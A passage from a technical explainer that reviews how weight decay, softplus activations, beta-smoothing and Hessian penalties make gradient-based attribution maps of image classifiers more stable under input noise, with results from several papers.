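Proportional shrinking would also have ruined the training loss. With scores 70,000 times smaller, the softmax would give each of the ten classes a probability of almost exactly 10%. To keep the scores apart with such small weights, the network has to use them more efficiently, and weight decay does favour some weights over others. Suppose that, near its best value $w^*$, a weight contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}s(w - w^*)^2$ to the loss, where $s$ measures how much the loss depends on it. With weight decay, it settles at

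$$w = \frac{s}{s + \lambda}\, w^*.$$

For $\lambda = 0.005$, a weight with $s = 0.1$ keeps 95% of its size, but one with $s = 0.0005$ keeps only 9%. Most weights that fit accidental details of a few training images probably have a small $s$. If these weights also cause much of the map's sensitivity to noise, removing them would make the pattern more stable. Alternatively, weight decay may move the kinks relative to the images, because it doesn't shrink the biases in the exact proportions that would keep the kinks in place. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them on these networks, and the theorem can't distinguish them because it depends only on the size of the weights.

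In softplus networks, the scale of the weights does affect the pattern of the map. Since $\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(cz) = c\,\mathrm{softplus}_{c\beta}(z)$, shrinking the weights has the same effect on the pattern as lowering $\beta$. If we shrink all the layers as above, the effective $\beta$ in layer $l$ is $c^l\beta$, so the later layers become smoothest. With $\beta = 10$, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.005 increased the PCC at the highest noise level from 0.34 to 0.64. The gain with ReLU was also 0.30, so the additional smoothing doesn't seem to have made much difference.

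The softplus networks also show that the Hessian norm is a poor guide to stability when networks differ in scale. With $\beta = 10$ and $\lambda = 0.005$, the average Hessian norm is 9.5 and the PCC is 0.64. A network trained with a direct penalty on the Hessian instead of weight decay has more stable maps, with a PCC of 0.73, even though its norm is more than twice as high, at 21.5. Weight decay probably lowers the norm partly by reducing the network's scale, which doesn't affect the rescaled maps.

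### Attributions that remove features

Weight decay has a more direct theoretical justification for attribution methods that don't use gradients. Removal-based methods withhold some features from the model and observe how the prediction changes. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, analyse a family of these methods. Occlusion, the simplest, removes one feature at a time and records how much the prediction drops. Shapley values average the effect of adding a feature to every possible combination of the others. LIME, RISE and Banzhaf values combine the predictions in other ways.

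A model needs a value for every feature, so "removing" one means replacing it. The replacement can be a fixed baseline, a random value from the dataset, or a random value that is plausible given the remaining features. For $g = x_1x_2$ at the input (2, 3) with a baseline of zero, occlusion gives the map (6, 6), because removing either feature lowers the score from 6 to 0. Shapley values give (3, 3).

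The stability of these maps depends on the model's Lipschitz constant $K$, the smallest number for which

$$|g(x) - g(x')| \le K\,\|x - x'\|$$

holds for all pairs of inputs. In other words, $K$ is the steepest slope of the output. The proof for Shapley values, Banzhaf values and occlusion is short:

1. If the input changes by $\delta$, a prediction with some features removed changes by at most $K\|\delta\|$. This holds for replacement by baseline values or by random values from the dataset.
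2. Each score is a weighted average of differences between two such predictions, one with the feature and one without it. It therefore changes by at most $2K\|\delta\|$.
3. With $d$ features, the length of the change in the whole map is at most $2\sqrt{d}\,K\|\delta\|$.

When the replacement values depend on the remaining features, the bound has an extra term, because changing the input also changes which replacements are plausible.

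The bound limits the slope but not the curvature, so it still holds for functions with kinks. For the neuron ReLU$(x_1 - x_2)$, moving the input from (1.01, 1) to (0.99, 1) changes the gradient map from (1, −1) to (0, 0). The Shapley values, with a baseline of zero, change only from (0.51, −0.50) to (0.495, −0.495).

The Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is at most the product of its weight norms, so Lin and colleagues expected weight decay to stabilise removal-based maps. They tested this on four datasets:

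| Dataset | Network | Range of λ |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical measurements of 4,898 white wines | Fully connected, three hidden layers | 0 to 0.01 |
| MNIST | Small convolutional network | 0 to 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.0075 to 0.075 |
| Imagenette, ten classes of ImageNet | ResNet-50, already trained on ImageNet | 0.005 to 0.05 |

The wine network predicts from 11 measurements whether a wine is rated above 6. For the images, the features are square patches instead of single pixels. Lin and colleagues changed each input in random directions by fixed lengths and measured the distance between the attribution maps before and after. On the wine data and MNIST, the distance fell as $\lambda$ increased, for every length they tried and for all five attribution methods. Occlusion, RISE and Shapley values showed similar trends on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Strong weight decay lowered accuracy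 on Imagenette, but accuracy changed little on the other three datasets.

However, the distance between two maps depends on the scale of their scores. In a separate experiment with logistic regression, Lin and colleagues multiplied all the trained coefficients by factors from 0.05 to 2, and the largest difference between maps grew in proportion. A model with smaller coefficients therefore appears more robust on this measure because all its scores are smaller. For the wine data and MNIST, they also calculated Pearson and Spearman correlations, which ignore the overall size of the scores, and these improved with weight decay too. The results for CIFAR-10 and Imagenette include only distances, so they can't show whether the pattern of scores became more stable, and they don't include a network trained without weight decay for comparison.

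The theory is also hard to apply to the two ResNets, because these architectures normally contain batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each channel to a standard spread. If the weights before such a layer shrink, the rescaling cancels the change. A smaller product of weight norms then doesn't mean a smaller Lipschitz constant, so any benefit must again come from how weight decay alters training.

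Like the noise in the 2020 paper, the changes to the inputs were random rather than chosen to do harm. Some were also easy to see. The longest change on Imagenette had a length of 400, which is about 1 unit per colour value for a 224 × 224 pixel image whose values have been normalised to an average of zero.

A short search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that varies weight decay and measures the stability of attribution maps. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) reports experiments with weight decay, but they measure accuracy. Its networks learn from masks that show which parts of the training images are misleading. On the DecoyDERM dataset, weight decay was one of the most critical settings, because too much can cause training to ignore the masks. The single-neuron bound of Bhusal and colleagues also includes the size of the weights, but their experiments compare ordinary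 training with adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images. The evidence that weight decay stabilises the pattern of gradient maps therefore still comes mainly from one small network on CIFAR-10.

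## Smooth activation functions

By Theorem 1, a smoother activation function lowers the bound on the Hessian, as long as the weights don't grow. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues replaced ReLU with the smoother softplus in trained networks, but only to compute attribution maps. In 2020, they trained networks with softplus from the start. The 2019 method needs no retraining and cannot affect accuracy, but its maps no longer come from the network that makes the predictions.

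### Smoothing only the map

The 2019 method, β-smoothing, takes a trained ReLU network, replaces every ReLU with a softplus that has a small $\beta$, keeps the weights, and computes the map of the modified network. The original network still makes the prediction. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a $\beta$ of around 1 works well, which is much lower than the values between 10 and 100 that they mostly used in their attack.

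In the two-neuron example, softplus with $\beta = 1$ reduced the change in the map between $P$ and $Q$ from 1.41 to 0.046, because it rounds the two kinks so widely that crossing them barely changes the map.

Dombrowski and colleagues first tried the method on images they had already manipulated, recomputing the maps with lower and lower values of $\beta$. As $\beta$ fell, the maps gradually changed from resembling the attacker's target back to the original map. This worked for all six attribution methods. Increasing the noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect.

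These images came from attacks on the unsmoothed maps. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can include it in the search, so Dombrowski and colleagues also attacked smoothed maps directly, with $\beta = 0.8$. The manipulated maps matched their targets less closely than in the attacks on unsmoothed maps, as measured by MSE, PCC and SSIM, even though the changes to the images were about as large or slightly larger. SmoothGrad gave about the same protection, but neither method rules out a targeted attack.

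The comparison may overstate the benefit, because the attacks on β-smoothed maps were less thorough for five of the six methods. For gradient maps, the search took 500 steps instead of 1,500 and used a quarter of the learning rate. A longer search might have come closer to the target. But the images had already changed at least as much as in the original attacks, so further steps might have made the manipulation easier to see.

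### The link to SmoothGrad

The similar results are no coincidence. For a network with a single neuron, $g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x)$, Dombrowski and colleagues relate the two methods by a theorem:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\nabla g(x - \epsilon)\big] = \nabla\, \mathrm{softplus}_{\beta/\|w\|}(w \cdot x).$$

The left side is the SmoothGrad map, averaged over infinitely many noisy copies. The right side is the β-smoothed map. The noise $\epsilon$ has the density

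$$p_\beta(\epsilon) = \frac{\beta}{\left(e^{\beta\epsilon/2} + e^{-\beta\epsilon/2}\right)^2},$$

which is a bell curve with a standard deviation of about $1.8/\beta$. A smaller $\beta$ therefore corresponds to more noise.

The proof is easiest to follow with one input and a weight of 1. The slope of ReLU is 1 if the noisy input is positive and 0 if it is negative, so the average slope is the probability that the noisy input is positive. For this density, that probability is $1/(1 + e^{-\beta x})$, which is the slope of softplus. For example, at $x = 0.1$ and $\beta = 10$, 73% of the noisy copies are positive, and softplus has a slope of 0.73.

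With several inputs, the noise that reaches the neuron is $w \cdot \epsilon$. Its spread grows with the length of $w$, which is why the theorem divides $\beta$ by $\|w\|$. The proof assumes that $w \cdot \epsilon$ has the same bell shape as the noise on each input, but a sum of several independent noise terms is closer to a normal distribution. The two sides of the theorem are therefore only approximately equal, and their slopes differ by at most about 0.02.

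The theorem doesn't extend to deeper networks, where softplus smooths each neuron's activation separately and SmoothGrad adds noise only to the input. Dombrowski and colleagues still observed that the two methods produce similar-looking maps in deep networks, both much less grainy than the plain gradient map. The main practical difference is the amount of computation. β-smoothing needs one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy of the input, and people typically use 10 to 50 copies.

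### A map of a different function

β-smoothing produces a map that explains a different function from the one used to make predictions. At $P$, the two-neuron ReLU network has an output of 0.1 and the gradient map (0.707, −0.707). A small increase in the second feature lowers the score as fast as the same increase in the first feature raises it. With $\beta = 1$, the output is 1.42 and the map is (0.720, −0.023), so the second feature looks almost irrelevant. The smoothed map is very stable, but it misrepresents how the deployed network responds to small changes at $P$.

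Replacing ReLU with softplus changes the network's output because softplus always lies above ReLU. The difference at zero is $0.69/\beta$, and each layer passes these differences on to the next. In a deep network, the smoothed network could predict a different class. Dombrowski and colleagues noticed that, for small $\beta$, gradient maps resemble those of guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution, so the choice of $\beta$ affects the kind of map the user gets.

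Smoothing is reasonable because details that hardly affect the output can dominate an exact gradient. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) analyses this by splitting a function into waves of different frequencies. Taking the gradient amplifies each wave in proportion to its frequency, and averaging over noise counteracts this by weakening the high frequencies.

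The function $f(x) = \sin x + 0.01 \sin 200x$ is a large wave with a tiny ripple on it. Its derivative is $\cos x + 2\cos 200x$. The ripple contributes at most 0.01 to the output, but it dominates the derivative, which falls from 3 at $x = 0$ to −1 at $x = 0.0157$. Averaging over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 removes nearly all of the ripple and gives a slope of about 1 at both points. Most users would probably find this slope more informative than either 3 or −1.

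However, the user has to choose the amount of noise. With a standard deviation of 0.005, the averaged slope at $x = 0.0157$ is about −0.2 instead of 1, so the feature appears to count against the prediction instead of for it. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that such contradictions can also occur in a version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients. They warn that users may be tempted to adjust the settings until the map looks the way they expect. They propose a rule for choosing the noise level and a method that combines maps from several levels. β-smoothing has the same problem, since the user also has to choose $\beta$.

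Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, try to measure how far a smoothed map departs from the real network. They call the function that the map actually describes a surrogate, $\tilde{f}$, and define the explanation gap as

$$\mathcal{G}(f, \tilde{f}) = \int \|\nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde{f}(x)\|^2 \, dx.$$

The plain gradient map has a gap of zero because it uses no surrogate. For most other methods, nobody can write the surrogate down, so the paper estimates the gap from the difference in expected frequency between the method's map and the plain gradient map. A map's expected frequency is high when scores vary a lot between neighbouring pixels.

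For a convolutional network trained on Imagenette with ReLU, the gradient map had an expected frequency of 0.39 in the paper's units. SmoothGrad lowered this to 0.29 but introduced a gap of 0.10 from the plain gradient map. The same network trained with softplus ($\beta = 0.9$) had a plain gradient map with an expected frequency of 0.20 and, by definition, no gap. Training with a smooth activation function thus gave simpler maps than applying SmoothGrad after training with ReLU, and these maps described the network that made the predictions.

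The indirect estimate is a weak test of faithfulness. A large value shows that a method has changed the map, but the map can be unfaithful even when the value is small. For example, a map and its mirror image have the same expected frequency, so a method that highlighted the wrong side of every picture would have an estimated gap of zero.

Theoretical work on ReLU networks often faces the same objection. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) extends its results to these networks by averaging the output over Gaussian noise, so strictly speaking, the results apply to the averaged function. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) stays closer to the deployed network. It describes attribution as a game in which players move from the output back towards the input and decide at each neuron whether to stop or continue. Rewarding randomness in these decisions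 produces the gradients of a softplus network. But when the paper adjusts how strongly its LRP maps concentrate on the most important connections, it keeps the activations of the real forward pass, so the maps still explain the prediction the network made.

### Training with softplus

Training with softplus avoids the objection because the smooth network itself makes the predictions. Dombrowski and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with four values of $\beta$ and tested its gradient maps with the same random noise as before. The table shows the results without weight decay or a Hessian penalty.

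| Activation | Accuracy | PCC, ν = 0.005 | PCC, ν = 0.025 | Average weight norm | Average Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 85.75% | 0.73 | 0.32 | 30.79 | undefined |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 85.61% | 0.81 | 0.34 | 30.01 | 503.61 |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 85.60% | 0.88 | 0.39 | 28.70 | 280.71 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 85.60% | 0.93 | 0.61 | 27.76 | 59.21 |
| Softplus, β = 0.5 | 84.51% | 0.94 | 0.67 | 28.84 | 39.06 |

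Lowering $\beta$ to 1 almost doubles the PCC at the higher noise level, with almost no loss of accuracy. Lowering it to 0.5 raises the PCC a little further but reduces accuracy by about one percentage point.

Softplus with $\beta = 10$ clearly helps at the lower noise level but hardly at all at the higher one. This makes sense if we think of $1/\beta$ as the width of the bend in the curve. When noise moves a neuron's incoming sum by much less than this width, the slope changes only slightly. Larger noise moves the sum across the bend, and the slope changes almost as much as with ReLU. A smaller $\beta$ widens the bend and protects against larger changes in the sum.

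The Hessian norms agree much better with Theorem 1 than they did for weight decay. At fixed weights, the bound is proportional to $\beta$, so going from 10 to 1 should lower it by a factor of 10. The measured norm fell by a factor of 8.5, while the average weight norm hardly changed. The theorem's absolute numbers are still far too high, but it predicts the effect of $\beta$ fairly well. (A figure caption in the paper has the Hessian norm decreasing as $\beta$ increases, which is the reverse of its own results.)

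Smoothing costs more accuracy when it is combined with weight decay. The PCC values below are for $\nu = 0.025$.

| Activation | Accuracy, λ = 0.0005 | PCC, λ = 0.0005 | Accuracy, λ = 0.005 | PCC, λ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 88.63% | 0.45 | 86.10% | 0.62 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 88.84% | 0.49 | 86.13% | 0.64 |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 88.76% | 0.53 | 85.44% | 0.64 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 86.80% | 0.63 | 83.35% | 0.71 |
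| Softplus, β = 0.5 | 85.36% | 0.67 | 77.60% | 0.85 |

With moderate weight decay, $\beta = 5$ raises the PCC from 0.45 to 0.53 without lowering accuracy, while $\beta = 1$ raises it to 0.63 but lowers accuracy by about two percentage points. With strong weight decay, $\beta = 0.5$ gives a PCC of 0.85, but accuracy is 77.60%, 8.5 points lower than with $\beta = 10$.

A likely reason for this drop is that the neurons become almost linear. When $\beta z$ is small,

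$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) \approx \frac{0.69}{\beta} + \frac{z}{2} + \frac{\beta z^2}{8}.$$

For $\beta = 0.5$ and sums between −1 and 1, the last term is at most 0.06, so the curve is nearly a straight line. Weight decay shrinks the sums, so more neurons fall in this range. A completely linear network would have a perfectly stable gradient map, but it could learn only linear functions. The max-pooling layers keep this network from becoming completely linear, but some of the stability at very small $\beta$ still comes from making the network less capable.

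Slow training may also contribute to the lower accuracy, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Mehrpanah and colleagues report that softplus networks usually converge more slowly than ReLU networks, partly because the standard ways of setting initial weights suit ReLU, and Dombrowski and colleagues stopped training after at most 200 passes through the data. But when Mehrpanah and colleagues trained on Imagenette for about 200 passes, until the learning curves had levelled off, the smoother networks still had lower validation accuracy.

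The 2025 study is also the best evidence that the effect of $\beta$ on gradient maps extends beyond one small network. It trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two sizes of Imagenette, with ten random starting points for each dataset. On average, expected frequency increased with $\beta$ for every dataset. Training stopped at a fixed accuracy, between 60% and 80% depending on the dataset, so that the networks were of similar quality. The study measured how grainy the maps are, but didn't test whether smoother maps change less when the image changes. The pattern also didn't appear in a vision transformer, where the version with a smooth activation function had slightly grainier maps than the ReLU version.

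In the tests by Dombrowski and colleagues, softplus also stabilised gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP. Laplace noise gave much the same results as Gaussian noise, but softplus helped less under salt-and-pepper noise. At $\nu = 0.005$, salt-and-pepper noise turns only three pixels black or white, because changing more would lower accuracy too much. If the three pixels were mid-grey, the image changes by a Euclidean distance of 1.5 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.28 for Gaussian noise at the same level. Such large changes to individual pixels can easily push a neuron's summed input past the rounded part of softplus, which would explain the weaker effect.

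### Trading β against the weights

A low $\beta$ does not guarantee a stable map, because, as noted earlier, larger weights can cancel it out. For example, the two-neuron network with $\beta = 10$ is the same function as

$$g(x) = 0.1\,\mathrm{softplus}_1(10u) + 0.1\,\mathrm{softplus}_1(10v).$$

In both versions, the map is (0.819, −0.215) at $P$ and changes by 0.43 from $P$ to $Q$. If we use 1,000 and 0.001 instead of 10 and 0.1, the network still has $\beta = 1$ but behaves almost like a ReLU network.

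In a deeper network, rescaling the weights of the first and last layers and adjusting the biases is enough, because the middle layers pass on the first layer's scaling factor and the last layer cancels it. This works for any two values of $\beta$.

For the same reason, the same $\beta$ can have different effects in different networks. If one network receives pixel values from 0 to 1 and another receives the same pixels on a scale from 0 to 255, the sums in the second network's first layer are 255 times as large for the same weights. With $\beta = 1$, the activation function then bends gently over the range of sums in the first network, but the range in the second is so much wider that the bend is practically a kink.

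Dombrowski and colleagues raise this problem and reply that ordinary training doesn't find the rescaled networks. They took trained networks with $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 10$ and converted each to the other value. Each converted network had a higher average weight norm than the original, and its norms varied more from layer to layer. The layer with 256 neurons had the largest norm in every trained network they examined, whatever the value of $\beta$, but a different layer had the largest norm in the converted networks.

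The measurements of the maps are even stronger evidence that training with $\beta = 1$ did not produce a rescaled copy of the network with $\beta = 10$. A rescaled copy would have the same Hessian norm and the same PCC, but the Hessian norm fell from 503.61 to 59.21, and the PCC at $\nu = 0.025$ rose from 0.34 to 0.61. These networks were trained without weight decay. Weight decay would make a rescaled copy even less likely, because it penalizes the very large weights that such a copy needs.

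This reply is convincing for networks trained in the usual way, but a low $\beta$ doesn't guarantee stable maps. Anyone with access to the weights can convert a network with unstable maps into an equivalent one with $\beta = 1$ by rescaling some of its parameters. To find out how easily a network's maps change, a user has to look at the weights together with $\beta$, or measure the Hessian directly.

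## Penalising the Hessian during training

Weight decay and softplus lower a bound on the Hessian, but they don't target the Hessian itself. The third method of Dombrowski and colleagues adds it to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \zeta \sum_{x \in \mathcal{T}} \|H(x)\|_F^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the ordinary loss, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of training images, $H(x)$ is the Hessian of the predicted class's score at image $x$, and $\zeta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Minimising this loss favours weights that classify well and make the gradient map change slowly around the training images.

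Computing the full Hessian during training takes a lot of computation. Backpropagation gives the whole gradient in one pass, but each row of the Hessian is the gradient of a different entry of that gradient, $\partial g/\partial x_i$, and needs its own pass. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so every training step would need 3,072 extra passes per image. An ImageNet image would need about 150,000.

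### Estimating the norm from one random vector

The penalty requires only the sum of the squared entries, not the entries themselves. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate this sum as follows:

1. Compute the gradient $\nabla g(x)$ with an ordinary backward pass.
2. Draw a random vector $v$ with one entry per input value, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Multiply each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of $v$ and add up the products. The result is a single number, $v \cdot \nabla g(x)$.
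4. Differentiate this number with respect to the input, which takes one more backward pass. Since $v$ is constant, the result is the vector $Hv$.
5. Add up the squared entries of $Hv$.

The average of this sum over many draws of $v$ is $\|H\|_F^2$. To see why, take the function $g(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 + x_1x_2$, which has the Hessian

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its squared Frobenius norm is $4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6$. The gradient is $(2x_1 + x_2,\; x_1)$, so step 3 gives $v_1(2x_1 + x_2) + v_2x_1$. Differentiating with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives $Hv = (2v_1 + v_2,\; v_1)$, and the sum of the squares is

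$$(2v_1 + v_2)^2 + v_1^2 = 5v_1^2 + 4v_1v_2 + v_2^2.$$

The averages of $v_1^2$ and $v_2^2$ are 1, because the variance is 1. The average of $v_1v_2$ is 0, because the two entries are independent and have mean 0. The expected result is therefore $5 + 0 + 1 = 6$, as it should be. (An intermediate line in the paper's derivation keeps only the diagonal entries of the Hessian, which would give 4 here, but the final formula is correct.)

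A single draw can be far off in this small example, where $v = (1, 1)$ gives 10 and $v = (1, -1)$ gives 2. For their CIFAR-10 networks, however, Dombrowski and colleagues report a relative error of only 6% with one draw. An error this small requires the curvature to be spread over many directions, so that the random errors largely cancel. If $r$ directions had equal curvature and the others had none, the typical relative error of the norm would be about $1/\sqrt{2r}$, so 6% would correspond to about 140 directions. Averaging over a batch of images reduces the error further, so one random vector per image is enough for training.

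Training also requires the gradient of the penalty with respect to the weights, which takes another backward pass through all of these calculations. The method therefore needs several times as much computation as ordinary training, though much less than computing the full Hessian would.

### Smooth activations and training images

The penalty works only with a smooth activation function. In a ReLU network, the Hessian is zero at almost every image whatever the weights are, so the penalty has no effect on training. It would be zero even for the undefended ReLU network, whose PCC drops to 0.32 under noise at $\nu = 0.025$. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore used only softplus networks. They trained 120 of them, one for each combination of their five values of $\lambda$, four values of $\beta$ and six values of $\zeta$.

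Even with softplus, the penalty measures curvature only at the training images. For a neuron with $\beta = 10$, the second derivative is 2.5 when the incoming sum is 0, but only about 0.07 when the sum is 0.5. Training can therefore lower the penalty by moving the bend away from the training images without making it gentler. An input change large enough to reach the bend still alters the gradient map.

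For this reason, a small penalty doesn't guarantee a stable map. The path bound requires a limit on the Hessian everywhere between the original and the altered input, and a low average at the training images doesn't provide one. Experiments are needed to determine whether the penalty stabilises maps at a useful distance from the images.

### Results for gradient maps

The table shows the softplus networks with $\beta = 10$ and no weight decay.

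| ζ | Accuracy | PCC, ν = 0.005 | PCC, ν = 0.025 | Average weight norm | Average Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.61% | 0.81 | 0.34 | 30.01 | 503.61 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 85.65% | 0.95 | 0.60 | 24.72 | 56.77 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 85.74% | 0.97 | 0.73 | 22.45 | 21.47 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 85.56% | 0.98 | 0.84 | 20.59 | 8.49 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 84.12% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 19.14 | 3.23 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 82.40% | 0.99 | 0.94 | 17.91 | 1.19 |
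| $10^{-2}$ | 80.07% | 0.99 | 0.94 | 17.08 | 0.43 |

With $\zeta = 10^{-5}$, the PCC at the higher noise level rises from 0.34 to 0.84, while accuracy stays almost the same. Squaring these correlations shows that the original map accounts for 71% of the variation in the noisy image's map, up from 12%. Neither of the other two methods matches this at a similar accuracy. Softplus with $\beta = 1$ reaches a PCC of 0.61, and strong weight decay with $\beta = 10$ reaches 0.64.

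Stronger penalties reduce accuracy. The PCC reaches 0.94 at $\zeta = 10^{-3}$, with an accuracy of 82.40%. Raising $\zeta$ to $10^{-2}$ lowers accuracy by another 2.3 percentage points and doesn't improve the PCC.

The penalty also reduces the weight norms, by about a third at $\zeta = 10^{-5}$, but Dombrowski and colleagues reject the explanation that it works by shrinking the weights alone. A comparison of two of their networks supports them well. The network with very light weight decay ($\lambda = 0.00005$) and no penalty has an average weight norm of 22.91, almost the same as the 22.45 of the network with $\zeta = 10^{-6}$. But the network without the penalty has a Hessian norm of 299 instead of 21, and a PCC of 0.39 instead of 0.73.

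The penalty also helps against Laplace noise. Like softplus, it helps less against salt-and-pepper noise, probably because that noise changes individual pixels so much.

### Combining the penalty with weight decay

Dombrowski and colleagues write that combining all three methods works best, which is true with moderate weight decay but not with strong. The table shows the PCC at $\nu = 0.025$ for networks with $\beta = 5$, with accuracy in brackets.

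| λ | ζ = 0 | ζ = $10^{-6}$ | ζ = $10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 (85.60%) | 0.74 (85.94%) | 0.83 (85.87%) |
| 0.0005 | 0.53 (88.76%) | 0.73 (88.31%) | 0.83 (87.75%) |
| 0.005 | 0.64 (85.44%) | 0.67 (85.43%) | 0.71 (85.26%) |

Weight decay raises the PCC considerably when the network is trained without the penalty. When the penalty is used, moderate weight decay leaves the PCC unchanged and raises accuracy by about two points. Strong weight decay makes the maps less stable, lowering the PCC from 0.83 with the penalty alone to 0.71.

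Part of the reason is that the penalty depends on the absolute size of the Hessian. Without the penalty, the average Hessian norm is 281 for $\lambda = 0$ and 7.5 for $\lambda = 0.005$. The penalty uses the squared norm, so at the same $\zeta$ it is about 1,400 times smaller for the second network and has much less influence on training. Raising $\zeta$ to $10^{-3}$ compensates for this and brings the PCC to 0.84, but accuracy falls to 83.07%.

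The best settings appear to combine moderate weight decay with a fairly strong penalty. With $\lambda = 0.0005$, $\beta = 10$ and $\zeta = 10^{-4}$, the PCC is 0.88 and accuracy is 86.54%, compared with 0.32 and 85.75% for the undefended ReLU network. The most accurate network, at 88.96%, has a weaker penalty of $10^{-7}$.

### Five attribution methods

To test other attribution methods, Dombrowski and colleagues compared the undefended network with one that combines all three defences ($\lambda = 0.0005$, $\beta = 10$ and $\zeta = 10^{-6}$). The defended network has an accuracy of 88.24%. The table shows the average PCC at $\nu = 0.025$.

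| Attribution method | Undefended | All three defences |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.98 |

All five methods become more stable, and their results vary less from image to image. For gradient maps, the standard deviation across images falls from 0.12 to 0.08. LRP's PCC increases only slightly because it was already high, but the share of the variation that the original map does not predict falls from 17% to 4%, compared with 90% to 47% for gradient maps.

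The results for LRP and guided backpropagation are more surprising, because no theorem connects the stability of these explanations to the Hessian. Networks whose gradients change slowly apparently also have activations that change in a more orderly way, but the experiment can't show why.

The undefended network is a weak baseline because it has no weight decay. For gradient maps, adding weight decay to the ReLU network raises the PCC from 0.32 to 0.45, switching to softplus raises it to 0.49, and adding the Hessian penalty raises it to 0.73. The penalty therefore accounts for more than half of the total improvement. The paper's appendix plots the effect of each defence on the other four methods, whose maps also become more stable.

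### A lower Hessian norm does not always mean a more stable map

The Hessian norm is a poor guide to stability when networks differ in scale, as the section on weight decay showed. Two more softplus networks with $\beta = 10$ confirm this. With strong weight decay ($\lambda = 0.01$) and no penalty, the average norm is 5.42 and the PCC is 0.66. With no weight decay and a penalty of $\zeta = 10^{-5}$, the norm is higher, at 8.49, but so is the PCC, at 0.84. The second network is also five percentage points more accurate.

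The norm is more useful among networks that differ only in $\zeta$, where the PCC rises as the norm falls. But training can also lower the penalty by shortening the gradients, which doesn't stabilise the rescaled map. To address this, researchers have proposed either limiting curvature relative to the gradient's length or rewarding the network when its gradients at neighbouring inputs point in the same direction.

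### Limiting curvature relative to the gradient

Srinivas and colleagues want to lower the normalised curvature, which is the Hessian's largest absolute eigenvalue divided by the length of the gradient. Penalising it directly would again require second derivatives during training. Instead, they derive an upper bound on it from the slope and curvature of each layer, and design the layers so that training can lower this bound with little computation.

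For activations, they use a centred version of softplus with a learnable $\beta$ in each layer:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(\frac{1 + e^{\beta x}}{2}\right).$$

With ordinary softplus, the offset at zero accumulates over layers. Applying the function $n$ times to zero gives $\ln(n+1)/\beta$, or about 5.9 for 18 layers and $\beta = 0.5$. The centred version always maps zero to zero and approaches the line $x/2$ as $\beta$ falls towards 0, so training can make a layer almost linear without destabilising the network.

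The convolutional and fully connected layers use spectral normalisation, which divides a layer's weights by the most that the layer can stretch any vector. Such a layer then has a maximum stretch of exactly 1. Doing the same to batch normalisation made the networks diverge or fail to train. Srinivas and colleagues therefore allow each batch normalisation layer to stretch by up to a learnable factor $\gamma$, and add the penalty

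$$a\sum_i \beta_i + b\sum_j \ln \gamma_j,$$

where $a$ and $b$ set its strength. The penalty depends only on these few parameters, so computing it takes almost no time.

The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, averaged over two runs. The "standard" network uses softplus with $\beta = 1{,}000$ as a stand-in for ReLU. CURE, an earlier method, penalises the curvature of the training loss, which it estimates from differences between gradients.

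| Training | Accuracy | Largest eigenvalue | Normalised curvature | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.42% | 6,062 | 270.9 | 100 |
| Softplus and weight decay | 77.44% | 1,053 | 70.4 | 100 |
| Low-curvature network | 77.30% | 1,144 | 69.5 | 160 |
| Penalty on gradient length | 77.20% | 777 | 89.5 | 270 |
| Low-curvature network and penalty on gradient length | 77.29% | 154 | 25.3 | 350 |
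| CURE | 76.48% | 979 | 116.3 | 500 |
| Adversarial training | 76.96% | 501 | 63.8 | 500 |

The low-curvature network reduces normalised curvature to about a quarter with almost no loss of accuracy. But the simpler recipe of Dombrowski and colleagues, softplus with weight decay, does equally well and trains faster. The new layers have a clear advantage only when combined with a penalty on the length of the gradient. The combination lowers normalised curvature to 25.3.

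CURE illustrates the problem with absolute norms. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue is slightly lower with CURE than with softplus and weight decay, but the normalised curvature is 65% higher. CURE also cut the average gradient length from 19.7 to 8.9, which accounts for much of the drop in the Hessian's size.

When Srinivas and colleagues added random noise to the images, the gradients of the low-curvature networks changed up to ten times less, relative to their original length, than those of standard networks. The noise had a length of at most 0.1, much smaller than in the tests on gradient maps above. The gradients were also those of the training loss, not the class score, so the improvement may differ for the maps people usually display.

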